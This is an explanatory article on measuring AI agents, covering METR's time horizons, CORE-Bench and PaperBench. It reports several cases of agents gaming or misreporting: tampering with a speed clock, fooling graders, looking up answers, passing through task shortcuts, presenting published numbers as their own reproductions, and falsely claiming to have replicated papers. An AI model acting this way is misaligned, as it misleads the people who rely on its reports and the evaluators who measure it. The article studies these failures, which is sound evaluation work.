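An agent with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours fails half of the tasks that take a person that long, and more than a quarter of those that take a person one hour. The five hours refer to human working time, not the agent's own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour and adds that many readers overstate its precision.

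A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between those tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all agents. When one agent attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. So if an agent with a five-hour horizon fails a five-hour task, a second attempt at that task probably has a less than even chance of success.

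### Doubling times

The early growth was large enough to see despite these uncertainties. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings, in just over six years. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

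The researchers also read failed attempts to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32, though it gave up too early in 16. The researchers attribute the growth in horizons to this better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

In January, METR (2026) replaced the original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected many others, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software in which the agents run, which made little difference for most models. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

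| Model | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and that such differences are inevitable in a suite without strict rules for selecting tasks.

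| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth per year, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The enlarged suite's trend since 2019 uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not test them again. The choice of starting year affects the trend far more than the choice of suite does. If the trend since 2019 continued, horizons would grow less than fourfold in a year, compared with 17-fold if the trend since 2024 continued. The trend since 2024 is also the least certain, because it covers the fewest models.

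In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic wrote in June that horizons were doubling roughly every four months. Both figures are close to the 131-day doubling time since 2023 and noticeably longer than the 89-day doubling time since 2024. Horizons have probably been doubling faster than the original estimate of every seven months for some time, but there is little basis for treating 89 days as the normal doubling time.

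### One correction and many defensible answers

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized large values of β. Such penalties are a common way to keep a fit from following noise too closely, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January figures above predate the correction, so the doubling times that depend on recent models are probably a little too short.

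The mistake prompted METR (2026) to examine how much other choices mattered. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| As if it had solved every task under 15 minutes | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
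| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, oddly, a better record on short tasks shortens the horizon. The fitted curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. The fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so these failures make the curve shallower, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

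The adjustment for noise corrects for errors in the task lengths. METR found that about 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. METR probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks listed as longest, which inflates the horizons of models that can solve them. It estimated the size of the adjustment by adding more noise to the data, observing the effect and extrapolating backwards. The result is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

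The result for private tasks depends on very few items. About 15% of the suite is public, including its five remaining RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 passed four of those five in 86 to 100% of its attempts, compared with 0 to 50% for Opus 4.5. This could be due to contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of the same type, in which the model must make code as fast or accurate as possible. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%.

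The difference between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is only slightly more than one doubling, or about five months of progress at the rate since 2023. Kwa and colleagues similarly argue that even a tenfold error in all the horizons would only delay their forecasts. This argument holds if the error affects all models equally. But METR found that noise in the task lengths had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5 and a large effect on Opus 4.6's, and an error confined to the newest models makes the trend look too steep.

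### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, researchers need both tasks that it usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026, the best agents were failing too few tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The longest horizon estimates therefore depend on a few tasks of uncertain length and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape where there are almost no data.

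When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it gave the horizon only as "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The model was probably better than Opus 4.6, but the gap between their horizons could be anywhere from almost zero to several doublings.

Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, written when eight hours was still a long task, criticized the small number of tasks. One of the METR paper's authors replied that the team had made as few as it could while keeping acceptable error bars. Four timed attempts at a task of one working month, or 167 hours, would take up to 668 hours, more than a quarter of all the human time in the original study. If people failed as often as they did on HCAST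 and RE-Bench, only about two of the four attempts would yield a usable time.

### How to count cheating

Agents sometimes pass a task without doing the work. For example, an agent asked to speed up a program could tamper with the clock that measures its speed. METR searches its logs for such cases with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide whether to change the grade.

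How METR counts cheating matters little while an agent still fails many long tasks without cheating, but it can determine the result when the agent's horizon approaches the length of the suite's longest tasks. In June 2026, METR calculated a horizon of 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating, and considered none of the figures robust. The highest is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the data.

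Treating cheating as failure gives the lowest estimate. This suits someone who wants to know how much useful work the agent will deliver, because a program with a falsified speed is useless. But it can underestimate ability, since an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating, as Claude Opus 4.8 evidently could on most of the SWE-bench Pro tasks where it had looked up the answer. Treating cheating as success is harder to defend, because the agent has only shown that it can fool the grader. The best way to find out what the agent can do is to fix the loophole and run the task again.

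### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents results from its tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's new task suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

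In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The old trend came almost entirely from tasks that a program could grade, so these results do not contradict it, but they make it harder to treat a long horizon on such tasks as a measure of general research ability.

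### Newcomers and maintainers

The people METR timed were skilled, but they were seeing the code for the first time. A developer who has worked on a project for years would often finish much sooner, so the same task would count as shorter if METR timed that developer instead.

Kwa and colleagues measured this difference on a small set of tasks from METR's own code, which had not been public. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents succeeded about as often as one would expect from the contractors' times, and less often than one would expect from the maintainers' times. If the same factors applied elsewhere, an agent with a five-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour.

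METR accepts the objection and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. This reading also fits the trial by Becker and colleagues, in which experienced developers were slower with AI on familiar projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used, had a horizon of about an hour on METR's scale, but an hour-long task on that scale might take developers who know the project well only 3 to 12 minutes.

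### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks have clear instructions, do not involve other people and come with an automatic grader. Much real work has none of these features. Kwa and colleagues rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

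This is good evidence that agents had improved on more than the tidiest problems. It is weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because even the messiest tasks in the suite had an automatic grader, and the comparison ended with models from early 2025. METR also notes that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result, as in its study of maintainers.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-benchVerified, using the screeners' estimates of how long each repair would take. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from the same period. The likely cause is that the screeners imagined an engineer who already knew the code, and underestimated the time for the easiest repairs most. This shortens the measured horizons of weak models and makes growth look faster. The steep trend on this second benchmark is therefore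 weaker independent confirmation than it seems.

### Why 50%

Most employers would not accept a success rate of 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but doubled almost as quickly, every 204 days compared with 207. The choice of success rate therefore affects the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate. The gap can be larger for individual models, and was nearly elevenfold for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite.

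METR does not report time horizons at 99% success because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. The curve fitted for Opus 4.5 predicts 99% success only on tasks of up to 7 seconds, but that figure reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability.

Toby Ord, a philosopher, suggests a different shape in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive substance decays:

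P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Under this model, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. For Opus 4.5, this would give 93 minutes at 80% and 4 minutes at 99%. The model also predicts 10% success on 16-hour tasks, while METR's curve, with the same 50% horizon, predicts 33%. Kwa and colleagues measured larger gaps between the 50% and 80% horizons than a constant risk would produce, so real success rates seem to fall more gradually. One reason may be that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, as the results for GPT-5 suggest.

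### Whether human time measures difficulty

The horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is generally true of METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether it holds across the whole range of task lengths. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses students' right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. They treated 26 AI models as the students and METR's 228 tasks as the questions, then compared each task's estimated difficulty for AI with the time it takes people.

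Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. A curve that is flat in this range also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's straight-line assumption on all 12 measures the researchers tried. The largest corrections affected models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, including GPT-4o.

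Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. The rise in ability on these tasks therefore seems well supported, but its conversion into minutes and hours is not equally reliable everywhere.

*How to game the METR plot* raises the related doubt that the horizon may add little information beyond the share of tasks an agent passes. It also points out that in 2025, when leading models had horizons of one to four hours, the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. METR's comparison of public and private tasks partly answers this concern, because it would reveal training on the published tasks themselves.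 It would not reveal training on the same topics, since that would help with the private tasks too.

Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several other domains, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian cite two findings of little correlation between human time and AI success, one by METR in video understanding and one by another group across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the correlation is this weak, a single horizon for AI in general would have little meaning, even if it were measured carefully.

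### From hours to months

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a one-month horizon (167 working hours). They chose one month because new employees take about that long to become useful, and because a system with that horizon might build large applications on its own. Their central estimate for when AI would reach it was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would put the date around 2027. The interval covers only uncertainty in the data, and the researchers expected most of the real uncertainty to come from changes in the trend and from differences between their tasks and real work.

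The same calculation, starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon in spring 2026, depends heavily on the doubling time. A month-long horizon is 3.4 doublings away, which would take about 10 months at 89 days per doubling, 15 months at 131 days and 22 months at 196 days. The starting point is equally uncertain. At 131 days per doubling, it would take about 7 months if the true horizon was 55 hours, and between 18 and 19 months if it was 8.5 hours.

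All these dates assume that month-long tasks continue the pattern of shorter ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why they should. Difficulty for AI could rise steeply with human time beyond 30 hours, or it could level off again as it did between 2 and 30 minutes. The tasks would also have to be hard to split among people. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. It wants work such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. Month-long work of this kind also tends to involve changing goals and working with other people, which the existing suite largely leaves out.

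Horizons estimated from records of actual use are much shorter than the extrapolated ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam estimates the 80% horizon on AI companies' internal tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes for OpenAI.

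## CORE-Bench and rerunning authors' code

Month-long research projects are hard to grade automatically, but some routine tasks within them are easy to grade. Scientists who want to check a paper or build on it often begin by rerunning its code, and a program can check their results against the correct numbers. Rerunning code can be difficult. Siegel and colleagues looked at a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tried to reproduce 28 machine learning papers that came with code and data. The researchers fully reproduced 18 and failed on six even after talking to the papers' authors.

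CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can rerun a paper's code. The agent receives the code and data, has to get the code to run, and answers questions about the output.

### Ninety papers at three levels

Siegel and colleagues selected CORE-Bench's 90 papers from 5,090 deposits on CodeOcean, a website where researchers deposit code together with the data and software it needs. Of these papers, 37 are in computer science, 28 in social science and 25 in medicine. Each paper's code is in Python or R, runs in under 45 minutes and gives nearly the same results every time. Siegel's team wrote 181 questions about the outputs, between one and eight per paper.

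Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks. On the easy level, the agent gets the output of a finished run and only has to find the answers. On the medium level, it gets instructions and a Dockerfile, a file that specifies how to build the right software environment. On the hard level, it gets only the authors' README and has to install everything and work out which command to run.

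Some questions ask for a number in the text output, such as a neural network's test accuracy after ten rounds of training. Others ask for something in a figure, such as the label of a line. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a hard-level task in which the agent has to report how well a classifier performs. The program crashes because its folder path is too long, which stops the helper processes that load the data from communicating. Successful agents found the cause, switched off the helper processes, reran the program and read off the result, none of which required them to judge the science.

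To grade the answers, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times themselves. The grading program accepts any number within the 95% prediction interval

x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where x̄ is the mean of the n = 3 runs, s is their standard deviation and t is 4.30. If the runs gave accuracies of 81%, 82% and 83%, the program would accept anything from about 77% to 87%. The agent passes a task only if all its answers are right. But just 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For numerical answers that never vary, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value, so a difference in the last decimal place could turn a correct answer into a failure.

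### From 21% to "solved"

When the benchmark came out in September 2024, the best agent was GPT-4o running in CORE-Agent, a scaffold that the researchers had adapted to these tasks. On the 45 papers reserved for testing, it solved 60.0% of the easy tasks, 57.8% of the medium ones and 21.5% of the hard ones. The same model solved only 6.7% of the hard tasks in AutoGPT, the general-purpose scaffold on which CORE-Agent was based. Agents often got stuck trying repeatedly to install the same software library. On the practice papers, raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task increased GPT-4o's score only from 26% to 31%.

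Scores on the hard level then rose steadily but not fast. Princeton's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists best scores of 37.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, released that August. In November, the newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 42.2% in CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and questioned some of the grades. On 3 December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's makers, declared in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the hard level was solved.

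| Claude Opus 4.5 on the hard level | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 19 of 45 | 42% |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 35 of 45 | 78% |
| Claude Code, after people rechecked the grades | 42 of 44 | 95% |

Switching the scaffold from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, and the run cost about half as much. The switch also put Opus 4.5 ahead of the older Opus 4.1, which scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code. Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weak models but hindered a strong one.

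The other 17 points came from regrading. Of the ten tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed in Claude Code, the team removed one because the data had disappeared from the web. Two were real failures, in which the agent could not install the right packages or picked the wrong result. That leaves seven correct answers that the grading program had marked wrong, although Kapoor puts the number of regraded tasks at eight. Some of these answers differed from the expected value only by a rounding error, and in other cases the agent had answered an ambiguous question in a way the benchmark's makers had not foreseen.

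### Faults that favoured the agents

The December recheck was a search for correct answers that the program had marked wrong, so it could only raise the score. Nadgir and colleagues, including Kapoor and Siegel, later had language models search the agents' logs for suspicious passes as well as failures, and read the flagged cases themselves. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20, with four tasks in both groups. For example, one question was how many arguments certain studies' authors had offered in their own defence, which an agent could answer by counting rows in a data file without running the paper's analysis.

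These faults were hard to notice in 2024 because agents that could not install the software rarely got far enough to encounter them. The team removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten to create CORE-Bench v1.1. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code solved 35 of the 39 tasks in this version, or 89.7%. The shortcuts had therefore probably raised its earlier score a little, but the conclusion that agents had largely mastered these tasks still held. Several newer agents scored above 90%.

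The new version also covers a wider range of scaffolds. In the table, "own scaffold" means Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for GPT-5.4. OpenCode is an independent open-source scaffold.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

The gap for Opus 4.5 has shrunk from 36 points to under 8, a difference of three tasks that could be due to chance. The repaired grading, the replaced tasks or different settings could all have contributed to the narrowing. The jump from 42% to 78% did occur between two particular runs, but it is a poor estimate of how much Claude Code helps in general. Opus 4.6 even did best in CORE-Agent, which is evidence against the theory that newer Claude models need Claude Code. Time limits may explain part of that result.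 CORE-Agent had five hours per task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. Five of the seven failures in Claude Code were timeouts, including one in which the agent had already computed the right answer.

For GPT-5.4, the scaffold still makes a 44-point difference, far too large to be chance. Judging by the logs, this may be because of how the model got its answers. In Codex, it almost always took them from the program's text output or from calculations. In CORE-Agent, it read them off pictures of charts in 56% of runs, often after giving up on the original code. Across all models, agents that repaired the authors' code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote it. The gap was just as large on the 26 papers where some agents repaired the code and others rewrote it, so it probably isn't explained by agents rewriting code when a task is harder.

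Nadgir and colleagues also tested agents on 19 tasks, mostly from fields that the original benchmark had left out, such as physics and engineering. Twelve setups of Codex scored between 84% and 100%. There were too few tasks to tell the setups apart, but the high scores make it unlikely that the agents had learned to handle only the original fields.

### Less tidy code from social science

CodeOcean's deposits are unusually orderly. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) uses 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication from five online repositories. The files often lacked a list of the required software or referred to folders on the author's own computer. The researchers removed names and titles, blocked web search and asked agents to reproduce 221 results. Ten of these were impossible to reproduce because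 data or code were missing. The researchers included the others only if they came out identical in three manual runs.

| Agent | Single results correct | Papers with every result correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 93.4% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 62.1% | 35.8% |

Because the papers average about four results each, an error rate of under 7% per result is enough to leave more than a fifth of the papers with at least one error. The second column is the relevant one for judging whether an agent can work on a paper unsupervised.

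GPT-5.3-Codex had solved 97.4% of CORE-Bench v1.1, also in Codex. Untidy files probably explain its lower score here, since it gave no answer on 17.8% of the tasks, often because packages were missing or folder names were wrong. The test conditions also differed. Nadgir and colleagues gave their agents full web access, and one agent in CORE-Agent looked up a paper's published results when it couldn't find the data.

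Alizadeh and colleagues tested how much such outside knowledge matters by running both agents on CORE-Bench's 28 social science papers. Both agents got every paper right when titles and authors were visible. When these were removed, Claude Code's score fell to 81.0% and Codex's to 69.0%. The researchers conclude that the agents had partly retrieved the answers instead of computing them. Claude Code's results fit this explanation, because the agent still ran nearly all the code but gave more wrong answers. For Codex, most of the drop came from tasks it could not complete, so removing the titles and authors may also have made the files harder to run.

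The researchers found little sign that Claude Code was recalling the 54 papers in their own set from training. It did as well on papers published after its training data ended as on earlier ones, and it could fully identify only six from the anonymous files.

### Reproducing papers with and without an agent

Nadgir and colleagues then measured whether agents save people time. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 award-winning machine learning papers and social science papers. The team randomly chose who worked on which paper and whether they could use GPT-5.4 in Codex. Each person worked on five papers with the agent and five without it.

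Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with an agent. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 2.8. The true saving may be larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. The agent needed no help after the person started it in 19 of its 25 sessions. In the others, people stepped in when, for instance, it used the wrong sample of the data. People matched the published result in 18 sessions with an agent and 15 by hand.

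The participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they had the agent, which could have influenced their pace. Still, the twofold speedup contrasts sharply with the trial by Becker and colleagues, in which AI slowed experienced developers down. This study's tools were about a year newer, but the work also differed. The developers in the earlier trial knew their projects very well, while these researchers were working with unfamiliar code, and the agent mostly helped them by installing software and finding the right script.

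### Running code and judging papers

Installing, repairing and running research code is useful work, and agents can now do most of it. AI as Normal Technology's 2024 launch post for CORE-Bench, *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, already recommended AI for well-defined checks of this kind, while dismissing the automation of science as out of reach. But checking a paper also requires noticing when it cannot be reproduced, and CORE-Bench contains no such papers.

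Alizadeh and colleagues used their ten impossible tasks to test this. When the agents saw only the code and data, they always reported correctly that something was missing. When they also received the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents sometimes presented the published number as their own result. With a prompt that encouraged them to look for analyses close to the published findings, accuracy was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. Giving Claude Code the paper was enough to lower its accuracy, while the prompt had more effect on Codex. Ten tasks is a small sample, but an agent that copies the published result is worse than no check, because it reports a reproduction that didn't happen.

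*REPRO-Bench* (2025) tests only this judgement. For each of 112 social science papers, the agent receives the paper with its code and data, and has to rate how reproducible the main findings are. There are four possible ratings, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. According to *PaperRepro* (2026), REPRO-Agent, which was designed for the benchmark, got 36.6% right. Some of those correct ratings may be luck, because REPRO-Agent submits a default rating when its assessment fails. Newer agents may well do better, but the low score suggests that judging a paper's reproducibility was much harder than rerunning code already known to work.

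Even a flawless rerun doesn't show that a paper's claim is true. CORE-Bench compares the agent's answers with the output of the code, not with the paper. Suppose the training data for the image classifier in the earlier example had accidentally included some of the test images. The code would produce the same inflated 76% each time, and an agent that reported it would get full marks.

A rerun also gives little indication of whether the agent could have rebuilt the experiment from the text, because the authors' code already specifies details such as the exact settings and the data-cleaning steps.

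## PaperBench and rebuilding papers from scratch

Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025. The agent receives the text of a machine learning paper and has to write its own software to repeat the experiments, without looking at the authors' code. The team estimated that rebuilding one of these papers would take a human expert at least several days.

### Choosing the papers and writing the rubrics

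The 20 papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings, whose organisers had selected all of them for a talk or a special mention. Starace and colleagues excluded papers that were pure theory, described their methods in too little detail, needed training across several machines, relied on closed models such as GPT-4, or required new data from human participants. They then asked the researchers behind 42 papers for help, and those behind 20 of them agreed. The benchmark therefore covers well-described experiments that can run on one computer, and even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an agent could handle research on the scale of a large language model.

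Two research engineers drafted each rubric and one of the paper's authors corrected it, which took tens of hours per paper. They kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The agent doesn't see the rubric, but it receives the author's clarifications of unclear points in the paper, so it has less to guess than someone rebuilding the work from the paper alone.

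The examples in the table come from a paper on forecasting which questions a language model will start to get wrong after further training to correct its mistakes.

| Kind of criterion | Example | Number in all 20 rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The submission contains code that collects a model's answers on a test set and marks them | 3,674 (44%) |
| Execution | The test of the forecasting method without one of its parts has run and recorded its scores | 4,076 (49%) |
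| Result match | The recorded scores show that the forecasts are worse without that part | 566 (7%) |

Only the result criteria test whether the agent reproduced the paper's findings. A rubric could use only these, because an agent that matches all the results has replicated the paper. Starace and colleagues added the criteria for code and execution to give partial credit, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

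The total of 8,316 criteria is a poor guide to how much the benchmark covers. One paper, on neural networks that solve physics equations, accounts for 1,963 of them, and 1,815 of those only check that a particular run took place. Another paper has 69. This imbalance doesn't distort the final score, because every paper counts equally in the average.

### Most of the marks without a single result

Suppose the rubric for the forecasting paper has three branches: the method (weight 2), the main experiment (weight 2) and the test with one part removed (weight 1). The method branch contains only code criteria. Within each of the other two branches, correct code has weight 1, a completed run has weight 1 and a matching result has weight 2.

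| Branch | Weight | Everything runs, but no result matches | The code is correct, but nothing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Main experiment | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Test with one part removed | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Whole paper | | 70% | 55% |

If everything runs, the score is (2 × 100 + 2 × 50 + 1 × 50) / 5 = 70%, even though none of the agent's numbers match the paper's. If the script crashes on the clean machine before producing anything, the score is still (2 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 1 × 25) / 5 = 55%.

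In the first tests, OpenAI's model o1 averaged 24.4% in one scaffold. It received 43.3% of the credit for code, 4.5% of the credit for execution and none for matching results. These scores imply that the code criteria carry roughly 50% to 56% of the total weight. If they carried half and execution carried the other half, o1 would have scored only 0.5 × 43.3 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 23.9%. If they carried more than about 56%, its code alone would have earned more than 24.4%. The estimate is rough because the weights differ from paper to paper, but on average an agent could probably earn slightly over half of the marks with perfect code that never ran.

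### The scores of April 2025

Starace and colleagues gave each agent up to 12 hours per paper, a computer with one GPU, and internet access except for a list of forbidden pages, such as those hosting the paper's original code. They ran most agents three times on every paper. In ten of 646 runs, the agent used a forbidden page, and the run scored zero.

PaperBench tested models with two scaffolds. In BasicAgent, the model could choose when to stop. All models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming that they had replicated the whole paper or met a problem they couldn't solve. IterativeAgent removed the option to stop and told the model to take one small step at a time.

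| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | – |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the headline result, but o1 did better with IterativeAgent. Switching from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent raised o1's score by 11 points and lowered Claude's by 5. Starace and colleagues suspect that their wording of IterativeAgent's prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have beaten o1 in a version of BasicAgent changed only to prevent early stopping. The ranking of the two models in 2025 is therefore unsettled, and neither score was the most its model could achieve.

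Agents scored highest on writing code. With BasicAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 35.4% of the credit for code, but only 1.8% for execution and 0.7% for results. The agents' scripts ran on the clean machine for an average of five and a half minutes of the 12 hours allowed. Few of the papers' experiments could have finished in that time, so most agents probably never ran them in full.

The published standard error for Claude's 21.0% is 0.8 points, but this covers only the variation between runs on the same 20 papers. Its average on a single paper ranged from 5% to 41%. Treating the papers as a sample from a larger pool, as Miller recommends, gives a standard error of about 2 points and a 95% margin of about 4. That is far narrower than the 17.5 points calculated earlier for passes and fails on 20 papers. (Claude's scores on the individual papers average 19.8%, slightly less than the headline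 figure.)

Scores from single runs were much less stable. On one paper about statistical simulation, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts with the same scaffold. Starace and colleagues therefore recommend several runs per paper.

### Eight researchers and a model that stalled

To see how well people do the same task, Starace and colleagues recruited eight participants who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. The participants attempted four of the papers, with three separate attempts at each. They had nearly the same instructions as the agents and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. The participants worked part-time over four weeks, and time when their experiments ran unattended counted as working time.

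For comparison, the researchers let o1 work for 36 hours in IterativeAgent and graded its submission at several points. At first o1 was ahead, as it wrote a great deal of code within an hour, while the participants were probably still reading. After that its score hardly rose, and the participants overtook it after about 24 hours. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, their best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

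The comparison favours the humans, so the 15-point gap probably overstates how much better a typical participant was. The human figure is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average over repeated runs, and the participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about. o1's early stall is more informative because it does not depend on how many attempts each side had. On the full set of 20 papers, tripling o1's time from 12 to 36 hours raised its score by only 1.6 points, to 26.0%. But o1 dates from December 2024, and newer models can keep making progress for much longer on METR's tasks.

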